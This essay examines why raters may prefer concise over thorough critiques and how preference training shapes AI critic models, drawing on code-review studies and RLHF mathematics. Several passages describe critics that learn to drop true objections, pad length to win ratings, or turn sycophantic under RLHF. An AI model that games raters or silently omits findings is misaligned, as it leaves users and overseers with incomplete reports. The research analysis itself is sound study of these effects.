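# When Raters Reward Concise Criticism over Thorough Criticism

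## What counts as concise and as thorough criticism

A critique is written criticism of a piece of work, such as a code review, a referee's report on a paper, or an editor's notes on a manuscript. It contains one or more objections, each a single claim that something in the work is wrong or could be better. Some critics name only the main faults, while others list everything they found. Whoever judges the critique has to decide which approach served better. AI companies now train language models to write critiques partly from such judgements, which they collect by showing people several critiques of the same work and recording which one they prefer.

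The following function, in the programming language Python, should return a list that holds n separate empty lists.

```python
# Make a list of n emtpy lists
def n_lists(n):
    l = [[]] * n
    return l
```

A short critique of it names one fault:

> `[[]] * n` repeats one list n times instead of making n lists. Adding an item to any of them changes them all.

A long critique makes the same objection and adds five more:

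> - The function name `n_lists` is not very descriptive.
> - The variable name `l` is easy to misread as the digit 1.
> - The comment misspells "empty".
> - The function has no type hints (notes on what kind of value goes in and comes out).
> - A negative n gives an empty list and no error message.

All six objections are true. The shared list is a serious problem because if a program calls `n_lists(3)` and adds a name to the first list, the name will appear in all three without warning. The other five are minor. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses the shared list and the complaint about the function's name to illustrate work on CriticGPT, a critic model from OpenAI. The other four objections are invented examples.

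### Wording, selection and ordering

The short critique is concise because its writer chose one objection out of a possible six. Its reader has less to read and less to do, but doesn't learn about the other five.

A critic can also shorten the wording and keep every objection. The long critique becomes "Shared list; vague name; `l` looks like 1; typo in comment; no type hints; negative n accepted". That is seventeen words, four fewer than the short critique uses for a single fault. But "Shared list" will puzzle an author who did not already suspect the problem, and the author will lose time guessing what the critic meant. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a similar problem with an automatic check on calls to a text-formatting function. About once a week a programmer filed a complaint that the check was wrong, and in every case the check was right. The complaints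 stopped once the team rewrote the message to state which placeholder the function accepts.

Ordering keeps all six objections, puts the shared list first and marks the rest as minor. Google's *How to write code review comments* recommends labels for this: "Nit" for a minor thing, "Optional" for an idea that is not strictly required, and "FYI" for something the author need not do in the current change. Without labels, authors may take every comment as mandatory. Conventional Comments, a labelling scheme for any kind of review, adds a "non-blocking" mark for objections that should not hold up acceptance. An author in a hurry can then fix the shared list and skip the rest, which stays on record.

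Researchers use the word "concise" for different things, so their results need some care. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), on AI code review, defines conciseness as how briefly a comment conveys the necessary information, which is a matter of wording. *DeepCRCEval* (2024) keeps brevity and completeness apart, as two of nine criteria that its authors drew up partly from interviews with seven developers. Naik, Alenius and colleagues (2024), in *CRScore*, mean something else again. Their software uses a language model and automatic code checkers to list the points that a review of a code change might cover, then compares every sentence of the review with every point on the list. Conciseness is the share of sentences that come close enough in meaning to some point. Comprehensiveness is the share of points that some sentence comes close to. The overall score, which they name relevance, is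 the harmonic mean of the two:

relevance = (2 × conciseness × comprehensiveness) / (conciseness + comprehensiveness)

Suppose the list contained only the six objections above, each stated in one sentence. Both critiques would score a perfect 1 for conciseness, since neither goes off topic. The short one would score 1/6 for comprehensiveness and about 0.29 for relevance, and the long one would score 1 on both. By this measure, the long critique is as concise as the short one and much better overall. A finding that raters like "concise" critiques therefore means little unless we know what the raters, or the people who wrote their instructions, meant by "concise".

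### Nits, tedious objections and omissions

A nit is an objection that is true but minor, such as one about naming, style or a typo. The word is slang among programmers, who define it slightly differently. Google explains it as "Technically you should do it, but it won't hugely impact things." In Conventional Comments, a "nitpick" is a trivial request based on preference, while small but necessary corrections are labelled "todo" or "typo". Under that scheme, the vague function name is probably a nitpick, but the misspelt comment is not.

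A tedious objection is a true one that takes more effort to deal with than it seems worth. Many nits are tedious, but a serious objection can be too. For example, if two hundred other places in the program call `n_lists`, and a few of them have come to rely on the shared list, the objection is still true and more important, but miserable to act on.

How much true criticism goes unwanted? *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* has figures from one week in 2009, when hundreds of Google engineers went through warnings from FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for likely bugs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings pointed to actual bugs, and a significant fraction of those were not important enough to fix. Google now counts any warning as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive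 action after seeing it, whether or not the warning was correct. That is a sensible way to run a tool that people are free to ignore. It also erases, in the bookkeeping, the difference between a true objection that nobody wanted and a false alarm, which is an objection that is untrue. (A reviewer who wrote that `n_lists(0)` crashes would be raising a false alarm, since the call returns an empty list. In AI critics, researchers often call this a hallucinated problem.)

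An omission is a true objection missing from a critique, whatever the reason. The short critique has five omissions, and readers can't tell from the text why. Its writer may not have noticed the misspelling, or may have noticed it and decided it wasn't worth the author's time. Suppression is a kind of omission in which the critic could have raised the objection but has learned not to, or follows a setting that rules it out.

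The term "suppression" does not imply blame. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI that developers can steer with instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. It adds that a correct comment on style can have negative value, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook. A developer who asks for only the most critical faults knows that the reviewer will suppress other findings, but users of a critic that learned the same habit in training may not.

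### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a critic's objections that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct objections to a work that the critic raises. If the six objections above are the only correct ones, the short critique has a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/6, and the long critique scores 6/6 on both. These two measures therefore give no reason to prefer the short critique.

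The comparison changes if only some true objections count. Some studies count an objection only if it is also useful, and some look only for serious faults. Others use the resolution rate (or address rate), the share of a reviewer's comments that the author addresses with a change. If the author of `n_lists` fixes the shared list and the spelling but ignores everything else, only the comments on those two faults count as resolved.

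| Measure | Short critique | Long critique |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, counting every true objection | 1/1 = 100% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Recall, against all six true objections | 1/6 = 17% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Precision, counting only the serious objection | 1/1 = 100% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Recall, against the serious fault alone | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Resolution rate | 1/1 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% |

If every true objection counts, the long critique has higher recall than the short one and no lower precision, but if only the serious objection counts, the short critique has higher precision and no lower recall. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that Google requires automatic checks in code review to produce under 10% effective false positives. Four of the long critique's six objections would be effective false positives, even though all four are true.

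In practice, recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a complete list of what is wrong with the work. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), which describes an automated code review system, prioritizes precision, both because of the human effort such a list would take and because developers who face many comments tend to ignore all of them. To see whether developers act on comments, it uses an "Outdated Rate", which counts a comment as a success if any line it flagged changes in later commits (saved changes to the code). This measure can make a critic look better than it is. In the example, the shared list and the variable name `l` are on the same line, so an author who fixes the list but not the name would still produce two successes.

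Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, get round the missing list by working backwards from defects that somebody later had to repair. For each of 174 code changes, they know one defect that the change introduced, and they check whether any of the critic's comments identifies it. They also compute a usefulness rate, the share of comments that either identify the known defect or make some other valid suggestion, including suggestions about style. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known defects. These figures don't show whether it failed to notice the other defects or noticed them and left them out.

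### Recipients and outside raters

In code review, a colleague checks a change before it becomes part of the shared program. At Google, the author uploads the change, reviewers comment on it, and the author revises and replies until a reviewer approves. The author may commit the change only after resolving all comments. Some comments are only informational, but most objections require at least a short reply from the author.

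The critique also affects other people. Google cares more about whether colleagues will understand the code later than about whether review catches errors, because people read code many more times than they write it. A vague name makes the code harder for those later readers to understand, but they don't get to judge whether the objection was tedious. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found that catching defects was the main motive for review at Microsoft, but that reviews dealt with defects less than expected and also spread knowledge through the team. A beginner may learn more from the five nits than from the one bug.

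A review of a scientific paper goes to its authors and to whoever decides whether to accept it, a journal editor or a conference area chair. ICANN's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2026), for a conference on neural networks, treat reviews both as the chairs' primary input and as feedback to authors. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), authors had from 22 to 27 July to answer their reviews, then a week to discuss them with the reviewers and area chair, who continued without the authors until 10 August. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the chair's job is to "synthesize reviews towards an accept or reject decision".

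Organisers of peer review tend to distrust brevity. ICANN calls short superficial reviews damaging. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, can bar reviewers from submitting papers in the next cycle for egregious reviews, including extremely terse ones. NeurIPS asks for thorough comments on technical matters, not only on a paper's organisation or grammar. Organisers also don't want lists that mix major and minor criticisms. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to put experiments that would merely be nice to have under "suggestions" rather than among the reasons to reject, so the minor requests are kept but separated from the serious objections.

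Book editors typically make a similar division, describing the large problems in a letter to the writer and marking the small ones on the page. The writer decides what to accept.

The recipient of a critique is the author of the code, paper or book, who must act on it. An outside rater only scores the critique. The contractors who worked for McAleese and colleagues were outside raters. They compared four critiques of the same code at a time, using a form with separate questions about missed problems, nitpicks, fake problems and wordiness. A rater in this position has to read all six objections to `n_lists` without having to rename the function. An area chair is somewhere in between, because they must make a decision based on the review but don't have to run extra experiments.

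Outside raters don't have to fix the problems a critic lists, and it is hard to guess how this affects their ratings. They may take a long list as a sign of diligence, but they may also resent having to check whether each item is true. Some studies don't use human raters for the scoring. Pereira and colleagues had three language models judge the comments, so no person had to spend time scoring a long list.

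### Preference training

Preference training tunes a model to produce outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, rate highly. To train a critic this way, developers have the model write several critiques of each work in a set, for instance of short programs, and people record which critiques they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which of two critiques people would choose. The critic then writes far more critiques than people could read, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT along these lines.

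Suppose raters regularly pick the short critique of `n_lists` over the long one. An overall preference records which critique they chose but not why. One rater may have disliked the length, another may have thought type hints were irrelevant, and a third may have lost patience at the fourth item. The reward model gets the same training signal from all three, and that signal doesn't show that the five objections missing from the short critique are true.

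This leaves two questions. The first is what raters reward when they choose between critiques, which could be fewer words, fewer objections, a better order, or in some settings more words. The second is which true objections a critic stops raising after training on those choices. Answering the first does not settle the second. Raters might want only tighter wording, and the critic might still learn to drop objections because that also shortens a critique. Or raters might penalize false alarms, and the critic might stop raising anything it is unsure of, including some faults as serious as those on the shared list.

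## Why a rater can prefer a critique that leaves out true objections

A true objection still costs its reader time. Somebody has to understand it, look at the work to see whether it is right, and decide what to do about it. If that takes longer than the objection saves, the reader is better off without it. Trębacz and colleagues express this as a formula. They want OpenAI's code reviewer to raise the findings that maximise:

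P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the objection is true, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is false. The cost saved is the trouble people avoid by learning of a real fault. The cost of checking is the effort someone spends verifying the objection, whether it turns out to be true or false. A false alarm does further damage, for instance when an author rewrites code that already worked.

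### Two objections scored in minutes

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Objection | Chance it is true | Minutes saved if true | Minutes to check | Minutes lost if false | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nit | 95% | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.95 × 2 − 3 − 0.05 × 10 = −1.6 |
| Serious bug | 60% | 120 | 3 | 10 | 0.60 × 120 − 3 − 0.40 × 10 = +65 |

A critique that includes only the bug is worth 65 minutes, and one that includes both objections is worth 63.4. A rater who reasons this way will prefer the first, even though the objection it omits is almost certainly true and the one it includes has a 40% chance of being a false alarm.

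Even if the nit were 100% likely to be true, it would score 2 − 3 = −1. The bug is worth raising as long as its chance of being true is above 10%. So the formula does not simply reward precision. With these figures, a critic could be right to raise ten doubtful warnings about serious bugs, eight of them false, and to leave out a misspelling that is plainly there.

Trębacz and colleagues put precision first. They accepted modestly lower recall because people tend to bypass a noisy tool, which then catches nothing. People lose trust gradually over many reviews, so a rater scoring one objection can easily miss the effect. They call their balance an "opinionated guess", though authors change their code after about half of the reviewer's comments.

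A critic can also make a nit worth raising by making it quicker to check. If the comment includes the corrected line and checking takes one minute instead of three, the nit scores +0.4. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of AI reviewers on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that developers acted more often on comments in which more than half of the content was code. This is consistent with the idea that easier checking helps, but those comments may also have concerned faults that were easier to fix, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

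Serious objections can fail the same test. Suppose checking the bug means reading two hundred places in the program and takes 90 minutes. The objection's value then drops to 72 − 90 − 4 = −22, far below that of the nit. The formula has no separate term for the work of fixing a fault, so that work has to be subtracted from the time saved, which would lower the value of a laborious objection further.

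### Whose time counts

Suppose the nit is about a vague function name. The author already knows what the function does, so a clearer name saves them two minutes at most. But colleagues will read the code for years, and the clearer name might save the whole team ten minutes. If we count the whole team's time, the nit scores 0.95 × 10 − 3 − 0.05 × 10 = +6, though its chance of being true hasn't changed. An author who counts only their own time can be right to wish the reviewer had left the nit out, even if a team leader is right to welcome it.

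An outside rater saves no time when a critique catches a bug, because the code belongs to someone else. Counting only their own time, they would score the nit and the bug at −3 each and prefer whichever critique had fewer objections to check. Instructions can ask them to imagine being the author, but then they have to guess at time savings they will never see.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. They found that some considered who has to do the work a review comment creates. One interviewee said that anyone who runs an AI review on a colleague's change has to verify everything it says. Others felt freer to nitpick because authors now often handle comments through AI agents. If an agent can fix a typo in seconds, a comment about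 it creates almost no work for the author, though the reviewer may still have to check what the agent did.

Developers could also reward a critic for how much its critique improves an answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model revise its answer five times using each critique, and scored the critique by how often another model preferred the revision to the original. With a small Llama 2 model as the critic, the revision beat the original 81.1% of the time when the critic was trained on this score, and 72.3% when it was trained on preferences between the critiques themselves. This reward measures the benefit of a critique better than a rater's impression does, but it doesn't account for the time a human would spend reading the critique.

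### Objections read together

Readers are more tired by the tenth comment on a page than they were at the first, but the formula scores each objection as if it were the only one. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had the AI reviewer present its comments one at a time, explaining, "I cannot tolerate having to scroll back through 15 different things".

Medicine has better numbers on this than code review. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York whose software gave them reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and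 acceptance of new reminders did not fall steadily over the months. This suggests that clutter during the visit mattered more than long-term weariness.

This was a comparison between clinicians, not an experiment, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the drop. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the volume of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Still, even a small effect would matter. If the nit that is worth +6 to the team on its own makes the author 10% more likely to skip the serious bug, the critique loses a tenth of 65 minutes, or 6.5, which is more than the nit adds.

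Scoring objections one at a time can also undervalue nits. Suppose a comment in a program gives a waiting time in seconds, the variable that holds it is named `wait_ms`, and another file sets that variable to 5. A critic might find three nits here, about the comment, the name and the unexplained number. At −1.6 each, it would drop all three. Together, they suggest that the program may be waiting five milliseconds when somebody meant five seconds.

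### How training magnifies a mild preference

Suppose that raters compare a short critique, S, with a long one, L, and 65% prefer S. Developers commonly turn such figures into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each critique has a numerical reward, r, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other:

P(S preferred to L) = exp(r_S) / (exp(r_S) + exp(r_L))

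Here exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Setting the left side to 0.65 and solving for the gap gives:

r_S − r_L = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

The next step is to train the critic to earn high rewards. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the critic they started with, since the reward model is only reliable for critiques like those it has seen. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting critic writes critique y about a given piece of work, and π(y) the same probability for the critic in training. Training then tries to maximise:

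average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal solution, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when we divide the result for S by the result for L:

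π*(S) / π*(L) = [π_ref(S) / π_ref(L)] × exp((r_S − r_L) / β)

Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default. Dividing the gap of 0.62 by β gives 6.2, so the odds of writing the short critique rather than the long one rise by a factor of exp(6.2), or nearly 500. The table shows the effect of β if S and L are the only critiques the critic can write.

| β | Odds of S multiplied by | Share of S after training, if it was 50% before | Share of S after training, if it was 1% before |
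|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 65% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 78% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 488 | 99.8% | 83% |

When β is 1 and the critic starts with no leaning either way, it ends up matching the raters' split. When β is 0.1, the critic almost never writes the long critique, although 35% of raters preferred it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, even a 51% majority would lead the ideal model to give the majority's answer every time. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) At β = 0.1, a 51% majority would raise the odds of that answer only about 1.5-fold.

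Real training falls short of this optimum because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and the critic has limited capacity and training budget. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often four openly available models assigned a higher probability to the answer people preferred than to the one they rejected. The results were 19 to 59 percentage points below what ideal training would have produced. One method, which trains directly on the comparisons, rarely corrected an ordering that the starting model had wrong. The 500-fold figure also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. It is best read as a sign of how strong the training incentive is rather than as a forecast of the trained model's behavior.

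*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that light training makes a trait more common if responses with the trait earn more reward, on average, than responses without it. The paper studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. Reward models scored agreement above correction on 30 to 40% of the prompts tested. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

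If shorter critiques earn more reward, critics will tend to omit more objections. A few strong preferences can reverse this. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 65% of raters prefer the critique that omits a nit. In the tenth, the omitted objection is a serious bug, and 99.9% prefer the critique that includes it. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences add up to 9 × 0.62 ≈ 5.6 in favour of omission, and the tenth counts 6.9 against it. If the reward model can tell bugs from nits, the critic can learn to omit nits and keep bugs. But raters can only penalize an omission they notice, so if both critiques and the rater miss the bug, the comparison does nothing to discourage leaving it out.

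### When raters take length as a sign of effort

If 65% of raters prefer the long critique instead, every number in the table applies to L, and training produces padding. Raters may well have this preference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links the preference for longer answers to the difficulty of evaluating complex ones. Someone who can't easily check six objections may count them instead, and evaluators in a trial at NeurIPS did score padded peer reviews higher. The recipient then has to do the checking that the rater skipped.

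A longer critique does not necessarily contain more true objections. The critic may have repeated points, explained them at greater length or raised false alarms, and still missed the main fault. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers said that AI review comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time, and 54% said that the comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. These figures are impressions, not measured rates, but they suggest that length does little to prevent omissions.

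*Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows, for summaries rather than critiques, that training can make outputs longer or shorter. People's preferred summaries of forum posts were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, yet training on those preferences doubled the length of the model's summaries. In another experiment, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that gives no figures can't get them wrong. A critic that loses reward for false alarms can similarly avoid the penalty by raising fewer objections.

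Correcting for padding can introduce other errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, now penalise length so much that they prefer short wrong answers to correct ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a small language model. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither the rise in confidence nor the loss of accuracy occurred without the penalty. A critic trained this way might write fewer objections and sound surer of each.

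### Triage and harmful suppression

When a reader has limited time, a critic can justifiably prioritize the most important objections and leave out others. For example, a critic can leave out a comment about a typo in a personal research notebook if the only person affected would lose more time reading the comment than they would because of the typo.

Leaving out an objection is harmful when its benefit to everyone affected would have outweighed the time it took. The vague function name is a mild case, worth −1.6 to the author and +6 to the team. The bug that takes 90 minutes to check is a worse one. Raising it scores −22 if the fault would waste 120 minutes, but if the program's users would lose 600 minutes in all, the score is 0.60 × 600 − 90 − 4 = +266. A critic that learned from impatient authors would leave it out, and the users wouldn't know that they could have been warned.

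It also matters whether the recipient knows that something is missing and can ask for it. Newman and colleagues found that 38% of developers cope with the growing volume of code by not commenting on smaller issues. A colleague can ask such a reviewer what else they noticed. Asking an AI critic for more findings helps only if it still responds to such requests after training.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes two remedies for too many medical alerts. Some systems sort alerts into tiers, which keeps the minor ones available. Others learn which alerts to hide from each prescriber's past responses. This could work well with a careful prescriber, but one who dismisses warnings without reading them would train the system to hide warnings they need. The review reports that both approaches have proved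 feasible only in single-site studies.

Leaving out a true objection can be justified in a review for developers but harmful when training a model. Trębacz and colleagues distinguish the reviewer that developers use from the automatic checks that OpenAI runs while training models to write code. Those checks should catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. No developer has to read the results, so the usual reason for leaving out a tedious objection doesn't apply, and the model could learn to repeat a fault that the checks overlook.

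## Interviews and comment records from code review

Developers have to read every review comment on their code changes and decide what to do about it, so they are well placed to judge which comments were worth the effort. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird interviewed seven developers on four Microsoft projects. Each developer rated 20 to 25 randomly chosen comments from colleagues on their recent changes as "not useful", "somewhat useful" or "useful", and explained why. They rated 145 comments in total, almost 69% of them as at least somewhat useful.

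Most comments about functional defects (faults in what the program does) earned the top rating. Authors disagreed about nits (comments about indentation, naming, style and typos). Some rated them "somewhat useful", and others rated them "useful", explaining that the fixes may not be essential but help with maintaining the code over the long term. These authors counted a benefit that would go partly to their colleagues, although they did the fixing themselves.

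The "not useful" comments were mostly false alarms or comments outside the usual categories of defect, such as praise and questions from reviewers who wanted to understand the code. But authors also gave this rating to some comments that may well have been correct. These were sometimes about work for a later stage of the project and, in a few cases, about old code in the same file. Authors rated a comment "not useful" if they saw no immediate action to take, so a report of a real bug in old code could get the same rating as a false alarm.

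### From ratings to code changes

Bosu and colleagues wanted to study far more comments than seven people could rate, so they set out to build a classifier. They first labelled another 844 comments themselves, this time as either useful or not useful. After consulting the developers, they counted nits as useful, because nits help with maintenance and often led to changes. When all three researchers labelled the same hundred comments, they disagreed on only three.

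They had also noticed in the interviews that authors often responded to a useful comment by editing the code right beside it, so they tracked each highlighted line through later versions of the file and checked for edits up to ten lines away. A distance of one line worked best. Of the comments with an edit that close, 88% were useful, and these made up 78% of all the useful comments. This test became the first branch of the classifier, a decision tree that then used the comment's status (such as "Resolved" or "Won't Fix"), the number of comments in the thread, the round of review and the tone.

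As a check on the classifier, five developers labelled 125 comments on their own code and found 97 useful. The classifier classified 91 of those 97 as useful, along with 14 of the 28 that the developers did not find useful.

Bosu and colleagues then ran the classifier on about 1.5 million comments from Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio. It classed 65.5% as useful, with little difference between projects. The reviewer's experience with the code made much more difference. When reviewers looked at a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% when they had reviewed it before.

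How good these figures look depends heavily on the decision to count nits as useful. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern long-term maintainability. A manager who counted only possible defects would put the useful share at 15% or less. The remaining comments are not all nits, since a comment on maintainability can ask for a serious reorganisation of the code. The researchers had agreed beforehand that nits were useful, which also helps explain why the word "nit" was at least twice as likely to appear in useful comments as in useless ones.

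### Useful comments without a nearby edit

The nearby-edit rule missed 22% of the useful comments. An author may agree with an objection but put off the fix, and some authors at Microsoft marked useful comments "Won't Fix" for this reason. The fix may also belong elsewhere in the code. If a reviewer of `n_lists` warns that other parts of the program rely on the shared list, the author may have to edit those parts instead of the highlighted line.

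Reviewers look beyond the change under review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* studied comments on pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents.

In this 2026 study, about 6.5% of the comments named existing code that the change had not touched. Some only asked the author to call an existing function, which means editing the line under the comment. An objection to the existing code itself would not lead to an edit on that line.

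Like BitsAI-CR's Outdated Rate, the rule also credits comments for edits that authors made for other reasons. Microsoft authors need colleagues to approve a change before it goes in, so some may fix a nit just to get the approval.

Bosu and colleagues treated a nearby edit as one of several signs that a comment was useful, but other researchers used it as the definition. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2017) labelled 1,116 comments from a software company as useful if an edit followed within ten lines, and as non-useful if the edit came in an unrelated place or not at all. It classed 44.47% as non-useful. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats that figure in an account of what makes review comments useful, but the figure is the share of comments with no edit close by.

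*Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2023) traces how the idea spread. In 2014, a year before the Microsoft study, Pangsakulyanont and colleagues judged a comment by how closely it resembled the author's own description of the change. Meyers and colleagues later used clicks on a "Done" button in Google's Chromium project. At Samsung's research centre in Bangladesh, Hasan and colleagues built a system to reward reviewers for useful feedback, which it identified partly by nearby edits. Human reviewers therefore had a reason to favour comments that authors would act on quickly, some years before developers of AI reviewers adopted the resolution rate as a target.

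### Thoroughness at Mozilla

All these measures give the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful. This is a kind of precision, so it doesn't penalise omissions. Developers at Mozilla described good reviewing in terms closer to recall.

In *A Qualitative Exploratory Study of How OSS Developers Define Code Review Quality*, Kononenko and Baysal (2015) invited 403 experienced Mozilla developers to take a survey and received 88 responses. Of the 86 people who answered an open question about what characteristics contribute to a well-done code review, 33 mentioned thorough feedback, the most common answer. Another 26 mentioned understanding the change and the surrounding code, and 24 mentioned human factors. Only seven mentioned catching bugs, perhaps because the others took it for granted or thought "thorough" covered it. Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey (2016) also put thoroughness first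 among the things developers associate with quality in the published version, *Code Review Quality*.

The result doesn't contradict the one from Microsoft. An author can be glad that a review was thorough and still rate half of its comments only "somewhat useful". The survey also made thoroughness easy to praise, because respondents were describing good reviews in general, often as reviewers themselves, and hadn't just received a long list of objections to deal with. It's also unclear whether all 33 meant completeness, since later papers describe the same answers as being about "clear and thorough" feedback.

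Authors have a practical reason to want all the comments at once, though. One developer in a later survey said that "all concerns should be expressed at once" because going back and forth can delay approval. If a reviewer leaves the minor points for the second round, the author still has to do the same work and also has to wait for another review.

### Ratings of nits at OpenDev

That later survey is Turzo and Bosu (2023), *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* OpenDev is a large open-source community, formerly called OpenStack. The researchers sorted 2,500 review comments from one of its projects by type, then surveyed its developers and received 160 usable responses. Asked what makes a review useful, 44% of respondents mentioned finding defects, and 28% mentioned appropriate language, such as constructive criticism and clear explanations.

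The respondents also rated each type of comment twice, both times on a five-point scale. They first rated it from a short definition. Then they saw two real examples, with the surrounding code, and rated how useful they would find them "if you were the author". In the second exercise they were outside raters, because they had to read the comments but not act on them. The table shows some of the results.

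| Type of comment | Rating from definition | Rating from examples | Share of the 2,500 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality missing or wrong | 4.50 | 4.26 | 0.5% |
| Faulty logic | 4.51 | 3.71 | 2.3% |
| Missing or faulty checks on data | 3.81 | 4.50 | 3.7% |
| Documentation, including comments in the code | 3.83 | 3.63 | 33.3% |
| Naming | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.5% |
| Layout, such as blank lines and indentation | 3.12 | 2.71 | 3.9% |

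Developers had a low opinion of naming comments in general, but rated the two real examples slightly higher than the two about faulty logic. With only two examples of each type, this may just mean that the naming comments were good and the logic errors were small. Still, this suggests that a general dislike of nits is a poor predictor of what people will think of a particular nit. Opinions on layout comments varied more than on almost anything else, so a good number of developers wanted them despite the average rating of 2.71.

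Comments about functional defects made up less than a fifth of the sample, a share similar to Microsoft's. Turzo and Bosu advise reviewers to focus on these and give the lowest priority to documentation, nitpicking and any style issues that automatic tools can find. They also criticise the earlier practice of sorting comments into only two classes, because a suggestion to rename a variable then counts as much as a critical defect. Their labels improve on the nearby-edit measure in one respect, since a comment counts as useful if the author explicitly puts off the fix to a future change.

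### Length, number and tone

Code authors may not often face a choice between one objection and a long list. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports an average of two or three comments per request in open-source projects. The Microsoft records average about eight per review.

More recent work measures the length of single comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that code authors on GitHub addressed 60% of human comments, against 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from four AI tools. Shorter comments were more likely to lead to changes, but the correlation was weak, at −0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers mainly looked at correlations stronger than 0.3. The calculation also pooled comments from people and AI tools, so it may partly reflect a difference in how the two write. When the researchers analysed the AI comments alone,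 comment length was not among the ten most important factors, but the total length of earlier comments on the same change was. Code authors were more likely to act on a comment when there was more text before it. Reader fatigue would have the opposite effect, although a long discussion may simply be a sign that the author is paying attention.

Terse comments can have social drawbacks. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of people who write software for research, one respondent said that comments can be "rather dry" and come across as negative even when reviewers don't intend it. Bosu and colleagues used software to score the tone of the Microsoft comments. It rated 51% as "extremely negative", and 57% of those were useful, compared with about 79% of comments with a neutral or somewhat negative tone. The software probably mistook some ordinary criticism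 for hostility, given that it rated half the comments extremely negative, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Some additions make a comment longer but easier to deal with. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), a study of stalled changes in open-source projects, attributes 47% of the causes it found in line-by-line comments to communication and the review process, such as unclear direction and unresolved discussion. It recommends that reviewers state what they want changed, why, how the author can check the result, and whether the comment is blocking or optional. A comment about a typo that follows this advice will be several times longer than the single word "typo", but the author will know that the fix can wait.

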